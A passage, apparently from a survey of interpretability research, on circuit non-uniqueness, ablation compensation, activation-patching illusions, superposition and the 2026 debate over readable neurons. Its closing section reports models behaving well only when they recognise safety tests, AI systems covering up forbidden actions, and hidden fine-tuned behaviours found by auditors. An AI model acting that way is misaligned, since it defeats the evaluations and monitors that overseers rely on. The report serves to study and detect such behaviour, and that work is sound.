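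The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for where the network stores the algorithm's intermediate values. The test is the swap described earlier for causal abstraction, and a perfect explanation predicts the result of every swap. This can be stricter than the circuit test. Suppose we run the four-neuron network on (1, 0) but give c the value it has for (0, 0). The one-sided algorithm predicts "no", since neither case now holds, but the network still outputs "yes" because a is active. If we swap a instead, the prediction fails because c keeps the output at "yes". Neither algorithm passes if we match its steps to single neurons.

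Even so, Méloux and colleagues found that several algorithms could pass the swap test on the same network, and that one algorithm could match several sets of directions in the network's activations. The second result can easily happen when one layer computes a value and the next layer copies it, because a swap at either layer then has the same effect.

### Many circuits in language models

Language models also have more than one circuit for the same task, so this isn't unique to networks trained on a logic function. A language model's blocks contain attention heads, which copy information between tokens, and an MLP, a small fully connected network that processes each token separately. Circuits in these models usually consist of heads, MLPs and the connections between them.

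Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". They searched for circuits three times with each of several groups of tokens, ranging from common to rare. The circuits contained different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. But connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

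The researchers conclude that the search picks one circuit from a set of equivalent ones. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the tests distinguished between the two.

However, different circuits are not always equivalent. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices an analyst has to make and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the example inputs with equivalent ones can yield a substantially different circuit. Analysts therefore need to test case by case whether two circuits amount to the same explanation.

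Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied groups of 12 neurons, which are small enough that all 4,096 subsets of each group can be tested. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz recorded the activations of 12 selected neurons while a model processed the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Copying them into the model's run on the two-step question made it prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, copying the selected neurons' activations changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases, while copying those of 12 random neurons never changed it.

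In 17 of those 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's confidence in its original answer was lower, and in 4 of the 13 where it was higher. The link with confidence is tentative because Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results. It is plausible, though, because when the top answers are nearly tied, a small change almost anywhere in the network can alter the result.

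### When later layers compensate

Redundancy makes ablation misleading. In the four-neuron network, switching off a, c or d alone changes no answer. Switching off b makes the network give the wrong answer for (1, 1), because nothing then cancels a. Ablating one neuron at a time would therefore suggest that only b is important, yet the circuit cd works on its own, without b.

Large networks can also respond to the damage. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested this in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind. They used 1,209 prompts that test factual knowledge, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each attention or MLP layer, they measured two effects on the most likely next word's logit, which is its score before the model converts scores to probabilities. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the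 logit, with the other layers held fixed. The total effect is the change in the logit when they replace the layer's output with its output for another prompt and let the later layers recompute their outputs.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because removing a layer might also disrupt the layers that depend on it. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more than it had in the intact model. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading word, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, if a layer adds 10 to a logit, removing the layer makes it appear to add only 3.

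McGrath and colleagues give a simple formula for complete compensation. Let a part x normally equal u, and let the output be

y = x + f, where f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise.

If u is 5, the intact network has x = 5 and f = 0. Setting x to 0 changes f to 5, so the output is still 5. The ablation score of x is therefore zero, even though x supplied the whole output of the intact network. Veit and colleagues found that deleting one block of a residual network makes little difference, but the explanation there was that many short paths bypass the block. In Chinchilla, later layers also changed what they contributed after an ablation.

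Other researchers had suggested that dropout causes such backups, since it forces a network to work with parts missing. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation, because the model was trained without dropout. They guess that training may occasionally break parts of a network, which would favor backups, but they did not test this.

Normalisation may also explain part of the effect. Deleting a layer usually shrinks the running total, and normalising it then scales up whatever remains. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the opposition seen after a deletion already exists in the intact model. If one head always counteracts another, removing the second also weakens the first head's counteraction, so some of the loss cancels without any repair. This explanation fits the late MLP layers in Chinchilla well. In either case, the measured loss is smaller than the direct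 contribution.

Backups are also hard to find by ablation. GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 144 heads, has three heads that supply the missing name in sentences like the earlier one about Anna and Ben. Eight others are known backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model, which separated the backups from the other heads with an AUC of only 0.60. The AUC rose to 0.94 when the heads were ranked by how much their effect grew after the three main heads were removed.

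Removing more heads at once can reveal more of this backup behavior. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found that in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the backup response kept growing as the researchers removed ten heads one after another. But a complete search would have to try every combination of heads.

### An edit that works through a dormant path

Ablation can make an important part look unimportant. Replacing activations can produce the opposite error, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed with a network of three hidden neurons and no ReLUs. For an input x, the hidden values and the output are

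h = (x, 0, x), y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

Here h₃ carries the input to the output. The unit h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected, because its output weight is zero. The unit h₂ is connected but dormant, meaning it is always zero.

Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and want it to behave as if x were 5. We can replace h₃ with 5, which works as expected. But we can also edit the direction v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which does not involve h₃ at all. The rule for editing a direction is

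new h = h + (p′ − p)v,

where p and p′ measure how far the two sets of hidden values extend along v. Here p is 1/√2 and p′ is 5/√2, so the edit adds (2, 2, 0) to (1, 0, 1). The new hidden values are (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The difference between the inputs came from h₁, and the edit used it to switch on h₂, which the network never uses in normal operation.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for this in GPT-2 Small on the task with the missing name. They trained one direction in an MLP layer and another in the residual stream, each to make the model act as if the two names were swapped. The table shows how much each edit reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

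| What the edit replaced | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The edit to the MLP layer depended mostly on a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself, and replacing the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. All three edits worked in the residual stream. The team also found an effective direction in the MLP layer after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. Other researchers have similarly found explanations in untrained networks.

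They also found directions in a larger GPT-2 model that changed its answer about the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. The effect again disappeared without the disconnected part. This may explain why some methods for editing facts work even in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed the method that Makelov's team used to find the directions. They argue that an activation normally varies in ways that later parts of the network ignore, so even a faithful direction may have a disconnected part, which they see as just a fact about the network's geometry.

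Their main example is the toy network itself. They took h₃, which both teams think actually carries the signal, and removed its disconnected part. Changing the input from 1 to 5 along the remaining part gave an output of 1.8, so h₃ counted as an illusion under the test.

That figure arises because Wu and colleagues did not scale the remaining part of the direction, which is shorter than the original, back to length one. With rescaling, the output is 5 for both h₃ and the suspicious direction v, because the output depends only on 2h₂ + h₃, and the connected part of either direction lies along that combination. Without rescaling, v gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the result for h₃. Either way, the test cannot show that h₃ is the faithful direction. Makelov and colleagues concede in a footnote that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, since rotating the axes makes v the carrier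 and turns the other two directions into a disconnected and dormant pair. They argue that real models are different, because such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate components.

Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The edit to the MLP layer changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the edit to the residual stream, and they consider the MLP result a failure to find any structure. They also object that each direction for a fact was fitted to a single pair of facts, so the fitting could simply have found a direction that produces the second answer. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated the first objection, arguing that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one that shifts the preference by nearly half is significant even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

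The two teams agree that such edits can change the output, but disagree about what this shows about how the model normally works. The most useful evidence is the −8% from replacing the whole MLP layer, because the replacement should have moved the model towards the wrong name if the layer normally carried the names' positions. A successful edit shows that a direction can control the output. To show that the network ordinarily uses that direction, researchers also need to check that the direction's connected part varies between inputs.

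### How hard it is to find a circuit

With four neurons, we could list all the subsets by hand, but a hundred neurons have about 10³⁰ subsets. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether an algorithm could avoid checking them all. One version of their problem takes a fully connected network, one input and a number u, and asks for a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network for that input.

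This problem is NP-complete. A proposed circuit is easy to check by running it, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every network, and most computer scientists believe none exists. If the circuit has to agree with the network on all inputs, the problem belongs to Σ₂ᵖ, a class that is probably harder still. Even checking a proposed circuit may then mean considering every possible input. Counting the circuits is also intractable, as is finding one guaranteed to be close to the smallest. The difficulty remains in shallow networks, so depth is not its main cause.

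An easier goal is a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which works and contains at least one neuron known to be essential to it. Researchers can find one by switching off neurons one at a time until the answer changes, then turning the last one back on. In the XOR network, switching off neurons in the order a, b, c leaves the circuit cd. The order c, d, a leaves ab, and the order a, c leaves bcd, in which b is unnecessary. Many automated methods also remove parts one at a time, so the explanation a researcher reports may depend on the order of removal.

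These worst-case theorems show that no fast method works for every network, assuming the usual conjectures hold, but trained networks may have structure that makes the search easier. For example, if many circuits do the same job, a search that accepts any of them has more chances to succeed. Adolfi and colleagues also show that the single-input problem can be translated into satisfiability, a standard problem in logic that is NP-complete but that practical programs often handle well.

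Some narrower questions are also feasible to answer. For example, it is possible to check whether a behaviour survives every possible removal from a small, chosen set of neurons, as Yavuz did with 4,096 subsets. But Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests that trained networks are not easy cases in general, because existing methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. Worst-case hardness does not determine how well a particular method will do on a particular model, which only experiments can show.

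### Does an explanation need to be unique?

One practical response, which Méloux and colleagues discuss, is to require only that an explanation predict what a network does and help people change it. Engineers use different models of the same bridge for different purposes, and few people see that as a problem. If two explanations make the same predictions about everything a user cares about, choosing between them may not matter.

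The choice of explanation can matter a lot for interventions, though. Suppose someone wants to stop the four-neuron network from computing XOR and knows only that ab is a circuit for it. That explanation is correct and predicts every output, but switching off both a and b changes no answer, because c and d still compute XOR. They need to switch off what Adolfi and colleagues call a necessary circuit, which includes at least one neuron from every circuit that can compute XOR. Switching off a and c is enough here, because the network then wrongly answers "no" to (1, 0). Finding a necessary circuit of limited size is also NP-hard in general.

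An explanation can pass one kind of intervention test and fail another. In a separate experiment, Yavuz selected 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result carried over to new questions. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions made almost no difference, because their values were nearly the same for every question. The neurons contributed to the model's preference for the right answer, but the experiment gave no evidence that they held information about which capital was correct.

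The practical standard is reasonable as long as researchers say which predictions and interventions they have tested. Several explanations may then be acceptable for the same purpose. If they lead to different predictions about a planned change, such as switching off a and b, researchers can test that change next.

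## Single neurons in image and language models: tangled or readable?

Every neuron in the four-neuron XOR network has a plain meaning, such as "both inputs are true". Neurons in larger networks are often harder to describe. The most famous example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early Google image classifier, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated things are called polysemantic. Much of the field came to believe that such neurons were the norm. If they are, knowing which neurons were active for a picture does little to explain why the network called it a cat. In late 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and in a fellowship programme at Anthropic published evidence that most neurons are readable, but others disputed how much it showed.

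### Three concepts in two dimensions

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in models small enough to understand fully. A version with three concepts and two neurons is enough to show the idea. Give each concept a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

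A = (1, 0), B = (−½, √3/2), C = (−½, −√3/2).

To store an input, the network adds up the directions of the concepts in it. To read a concept back, it multiplies each stored number by the matching number in that concept's direction, adds the products and applies a ReLU. If only A is present, the stored numbers are (1, 0), and the sums for A, B and C are 1, −½ and −½. The ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, so the network recovers A exactly.

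With A and B both present, the stored numbers are (½, √3/2) and the sums are ½, ½ and −1, so A and B are recovered at half strength. With all three present, the directions cancel and nothing is recovered. The scheme therefore works only if the concepts rarely occur together. If each concept is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, only about 1% of the inputs that contain any concept contain more than one. A network that stored A and B separately and ignored C would lose information in about a third of the inputs with any concept. But if each concept were present half the time, 57% of the inputs with any concept would have more than one, and overlapping would be a poor choice.

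Neither neuron in this example stands for a single concept. The first has a value of 1 for A and −½ for both B and C, and the second is zero for A and has opposite signs for B and C. Rotating all three directions by the same angle would store the concepts just as well but give each neuron a different mixture. Superposition therefore discouraged people who studied neurons, because it meant that the concepts a neuron groups together would be largely arbitrary.

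*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that superposition is only one possible cause of polysemantic neurons. Two concepts stored along the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) do not interfere with each other, yet both neurons respond to both concepts. A polysemantic neuron therefore doesn't prove that the network stores more concepts than it has neurons.

If the hypothesis is right, the activations still contain the concepts, but as directions that involve multiple neurons. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues called polysemanticity a roadblock to concise explanations and used the learned dictionaries described earlier to look for those directions. Early results for single neurons were poor. In 2023, an OpenAI project had GPT-4 write short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2.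 The explanations captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. The same year, Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a one-layer language model on a scale that went up to 14. The median neuron got 0, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

### The case for readable neurons

Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, had also worked on the original studies of InceptionV1. In October 2026, Cammarata, by then at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its early examples. The essay is informal and presents this claim as a working hypothesis.

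Part of the argument is that the evidence for superposition in image models was always thin. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car detector in InceptionV1 whose output seemed to spread into several dog neurons. They thought the network was storing "car" in a combination of those neurons for later neurons to read back out, as in the toy example. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, so there is no reason to call it storage. Cammarata has also never seen another circuit of this kind, published or unpublished.

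It is harder to tell from pictures what the cat and car neuron responds to. A cat's face and the front of a car both have a round shape on each side, so the neuron might respond to something they share. But people can find a resemblance between almost any two things when they have to. A more convincing test would be to show the network a drawing of only the supposed common shape and see whether the neuron responds.

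The retraining experiments are better evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames an architecture that made the late layers overflow, and weak tools that made the problem look worse. After retraining with ordinary architectural improvements but the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If that result holds up, making networks easier to train and making them easier to explain are more closely connected than the history of residual connections suggested, because changes meant to help deep layers learn also made those layers easier to interpret.

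Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Under superposition, a network with too few neurons should use the same neuron for unrelated concepts. But the small versions had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger versions had several neurons for specific cars. This is evidence against superposition in these networks. The percentages are weaker evidence because they depend on what the person examining a neuron finds easy to interpret.

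The essay proposes that the remaining polysemanticity arises through what it calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron expands to detect neighbouring features as it develops during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, tracked the least readable neurons, and found that they had also expanded to neighbouring features.

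The growth history explains why two things share a neuron, but the neuron's activation is still ambiguous. We have to look at the rest of the network, or at the input, to know whether "iy" or "do it yourself" activated it.

### Poles and thresholds

The essay's most quoted figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters. Roughly 90% of its neuron "poles" had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and about 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

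A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. A ReLU neuron cannot be negative, but many recent language models use neurons that multiply two weighted sums of the same inputs x:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), with SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU and acts as a gate here, because it is close to zero when g·x is strongly negative. If g·x is 4 and u·x is 2, the activation a is about 7.9. If u·x is −2 instead, a is about −7.9. The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed list of weights. It makes sense to describe the two signs separately because they push the stream in opposite directions. Doing so also makes the count more favourable, because a neuron with one job at each sign counts as two clean poles, even though the whole neuron has two jobs.

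The figures depend even more on the cutoff below which the auditor ignores an activation. Cammarata's example is a neuron for the *Titanic* that also responds, more weakly, to stories about other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. If its activation were 10 for the *Titanic*, 4 for other voyages and 2 for steam engines, an auditor would find one topic by counting everything above half the maximum, and three by counting everything above a tenth.

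Using percentiles instead creates a different problem. If one token in 100,000 is about the *Titanic*, the top 3% of tokens contain 3,000 tokens for every one about the ship, and in nearly all of them the neuron will be responding weakly to something else. Cammarata opposes using the same cut-off for every neuron, and notes that the share of clean poles also changes with depth and with what counts as a single thing, such as whether two closely related idioms in different languages count as one.

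The tools can also make a neuron appear to have unrelated functions it doesn't have. When the *Titanic* neuron fired in apparently irrelevant places, it was often because the next word was going to be "boat". The tool missed this because it had looked only at the preceding text.

The 90% and the 1.7% from 2023 measure different things, so they don't show that neurons have become about fifty times more readable. The 2023 figure counted neurons for which a short explanation captured most of the variation in activation, while the audit counted poles with one main job. A pole could easily meet the audit's criterion but not the 2023 one, because its weak activations vary in ways that the description of its main job does not predict. The two studies also used different models and tools. Cammarata says the 90% is a rough pointer, included because early reviewers felt lost without a number.

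### Switching off the weak activations

In November 2026, Goodfire followed the essay with measurements on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every forward pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

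The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If the loss started at 2, an increase of 2.9% brings it to 2.058, which lowers the typical probability of the right word by about 6%. That is a small drop for removing more than nine tenths of the activations. It also helps with the threshold problem, because it justifies caring less about weak activations without relying on how they look to a person.

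In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, an outside group (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the test to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The group kept the allowed increase in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed per token. In all four families of dense models, which have no router and run every neuron for every token, the share of neurons needed fell as models got larger. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed rose, because the total number grew much faster than the share fell.

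| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The inneratom-ai group also found that the Goodfire test overstated how sparse its model was. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons (7.8%) in the chosen experts, but they didn't prune the shared expert that is always on in each layer. With the shared expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. With all the active neurons ranked together, it needed 12% to stay within the same loss. That is still a small minority, so the model is sparse, but less so than the 7.8% figure suggests.

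The router may also partly explain why the neurons look clean. An expert's neurons receive only the tokens that the router sends them, and on those tokens they respond to a narrow range of words. In two mixture-of-experts models, grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The group has not run this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself, so the result may not carry over. The group has also not yet tested the 90% figure, but is planning a separate study to do so.

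### Descriptions that predict

Sparsity shows that a neuron matters mainly when it is strongly active, but what it does then may still be hard to describe. Tigges and colleagues therefore traced the circuits around each neuron, meaning the earlier neurons that drive it and the later ones that use its output, and grouped similar circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They also compared neurons with random directions through the same activations, since neurons are a useful basis only if they do better than arbitrary directions.

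When a neuron is defined by its circuits, two groups of texts that look unrelated to a reader can belong to one mode if the network handles them in the same way. This definition is reasonable for explaining a computation, but "one mode" means something different from "one concept" in the older studies, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

AI agents next wrote a description of each neuron, and the team tested the descriptions in several ways. In one test, a judge model predicted from the description alone whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. This comparison is easy because most random passages have nothing to do with Colorado, so the description "places in the American West" might do nearly as well as "Colorado". Passages about Utah would be a harder test. The pet neuron of Oikarinen and colleagues raised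 the same problem.

The simulation test is more demanding. The team switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then filled in activations that a model had estimated token by token from the neuron's description. Where the neuron was strongly active, this reversed 73% of the damage that any such simulation could reverse. For example, if the best possible simulation lowered the loss by 0.010, the one based on the description lowered it by about 0.0073. A vague description should do badly on this test because it would produce activations in the wrong places.

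The agents also used the descriptions to write new text that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Together, these results are much better grounds for calling a neuron readable than a person's impression of its top examples. However, they apply to strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

### What a neuron adds to the stream

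A neuron that seems to respond to unrelated inputs can still have a simple output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, gives an example from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One neuron is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention the shared name, but in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the residual stream.

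Shone and Dunlap used a tool called the J-lens to read what neurons add. The lens takes the gradient matrices J from the section on depth and averages them over many positions in text (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). The average is a single linear map that turns a direction in the stream into the concepts it tends to promote.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This answers another old objection, that each layer might encode concepts in its own way.

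The 1% figure concerns only a neuron's output, so it is compatible with a neuron that fires on many unrelated inputs. The John neuron counts as clean by this standard but would probably count as polysemantic in a study of its inputs. The right standard depends on the question. The output is what matters for finding out what the neuron contributed to this answer, but anyone using the neuron to detect password-cracking would also need to consider its inputs, because it fires on text about Bible studies too.

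The measurement also has the same limits as the lens. Averaging the effects of tiny changes can miss what a large change does in a particular context, which is also a problem with using gradients as explanations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that very noisy gradients at some positions corrupt the average, and they propose a version that mostly discards them. Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off, so they did not rely on the lens alone.

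Even if a language model's neurons were perfectly readable, there could still be superposition elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, at least in well-trained models that use most of their capacity. Compression is far more necessary in the stream. If each layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, a 50-layer model has 200 neurons writing to the stream for every stream dimension, so their output directions cannot all be perpendicular.

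Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. In a space of n dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√n, so reading one concept while k others are active picks up noise of about √(k/n). With 2,304 dimensions and a signal of 1, the noise is about 0.07 for 10 other concepts, 0.21 for a hundred, and 0.66 for a thousand. A network might still work with this much noise at one stage but not at every stage, and Linsefors doubts that correcting the errors would be worthwhile. Linsefors also cites a method for splitting a model's weights into components, which found fewer working components in the MLPs than there are neurons. If the neurons were storing extra features in superposition, we would expect more components than neurons.

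On this view, the two camps may both be partly right. The neurons could be readable while the stream that connects them is tangled.

### Two readable neurons and one answer

Even if every neuron had a short and accurate description, an explanation of a decision would still have to show how the neurons combine. The small XOR network has two neurons that are easy to describe, one for "either" and one for "both". When both inputs are true, both neurons are active, but knowing this is not enough to tell that the answer is 0. The answer depends on the weights and on how strongly each neuron fired. Dividing the credit between the two inputs still takes a convention, so readable neurons don't solve the credit assignment problem.

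The number of neurons alone makes a language model hard to explain. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 286,000 neurons per token to keep its loss within the limit. A person reading one neuron description per second would need 79 hours for a single token. But that many neurons were needed to keep all of the model's predictions nearly intact, and the answer to a particular question may depend on far fewer.

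Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, and used gradients to trace the circuits of neurons behind a given behaviour. If neurons are that sparse, there is less reason to train a sparse autoencoder first, and because neurons are parts of the model itself, using them adds no reconstruction error. The inneratom-ai group has doubts about clean models, but credits earlier work from the research organisation Transluce with showing that circuits of neurons can be both sparse and faithful.

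Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. They conclude that facts are readable even though many neurons share them. This helps show which concepts played a part in an answer. It is less helpful for finding which of them were decisive, because several groups of neurons may each be enough on their own, as in Yavuz's experiments, and later layers may compensate for whatever the researcher switches off.

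There is evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining older image networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons in AlexNet with the principal components of their activations. Explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than those based on principal components, because the network's representations extend over many neurons. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so this result is not evidence against Cammarata's claims about recent designs. But completeness and readability are separate requirements, and a modern network could meet one without the other.

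### Text that the descriptions have not met

Researchers write a neuron's description from texts that activated it, so the description may hold only for similar texts. The LessWrong contributor testingthewaters made this objection in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a few days after Goodfire's paper appeared. They point out that people want to interpret language models largely to anticipate bad behaviour in new situations, where an explanation that works on ordinary text might fail. They suggest judging an explanation by whether it helps us predict what the model will do better than reading the prompt would.

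It lists several kinds of text on which to try the descriptions: made-up patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt, such as a series of observations from a randomly generated environment; strings of random words; rare tokens that make models behave strangely; system prompts; and prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

Goodfire's experiment with newly written text partly answers this objection, because the neurons responded to the agents' text as the descriptions predicted. But writing text to fit a description only tests whether the neuron fails to activate on text that fits. It doesn't test whether the neuron also activates on text that doesn't fit. That second failure is more worrying, because an unexpected function would show up as a strong activation on strange text that nobody thought to try. The Colorado neuron's rare response to tornadoes is a harmless example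 of what a description based on common cases can miss.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used neurons to detect harmful text without any labelled examples, choosing them by their descriptions, the passages that activated them most, and what they add to the residual stream. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained for the task. This suggests that the descriptions are informative about new text, but a developer who has labelled examples is usually better off training a classifier.

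Neurons were more useful where nobody knew what to look for. They helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that someone had deliberately fine-tuned into models. They also helped in studying "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Most of the methods that Shone and Dunlap tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and the neurons helped show how. Here a partial reading of the network was enough to answer a question that someone looking only at its outputs could easily have got wrong.

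### Two laboratories narrow their aims

Two of the leading interpretability teams now aim for roughly this kind of partial reading. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that the team had been disappointed by the progress of such work, including its own, and that near-complete reverse engineering still felt far out of reach.

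The reasons it gives are mostly familiar. One is superposition, especially across layers. Sparse autoencoders left a large error that showed no sign of going away. Networks also compensate after an ablation, so switching parts off does not show cleanly what those parts do. And models increasingly work through long chains of reasoning, conversations and calls to other software, so the computation to explain is much longer.

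If Goodfire and the Anthropic fellows are right, the first two obstacles are smaller than the team thought. Neurons need no reconstruction, although dropping weak activations reintroduces some error. The other two obstacles would remain even if every neuron were readable, so the late 2026 results alone do not overturn the case for the change.

The team also argues that partial understanding has already been useful. Its main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that behaved badly in 0% of the usual safety tests. The model had become good at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action in them. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction for "this is a test" from its activations, the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on it.

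Google DeepMind now recommends judging interpretability methods by how well they do on a concrete task, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. The team had spent much of 2024 improving the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders without learning whether the features were useful. Task-based tests were more informative. For example, they showed that the team had been largely wrong to predict that probes built on those features would work better on unfamiliar data. The autoencoders did help to discover things nobody had thought to look for. The team still considers full reverse engineering one of several approaches worth trying, and does not ask others to stop.

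Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives priority to work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The reasons have more to do with urgency than feasibility. Models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only their outputs and written reasoning may miss problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so.

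Lindsey adds that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its activations into text is proving workable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. The researchers confirmed their findings by other methods.

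They had good reason to check, because the training explicitly rewards a description only for letting the second model rebuild the activation, not for being true. A description could in principle do that and still mislead a human reader. Anthropic already bases some of the monitors it runs on its models on tools of this kind, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
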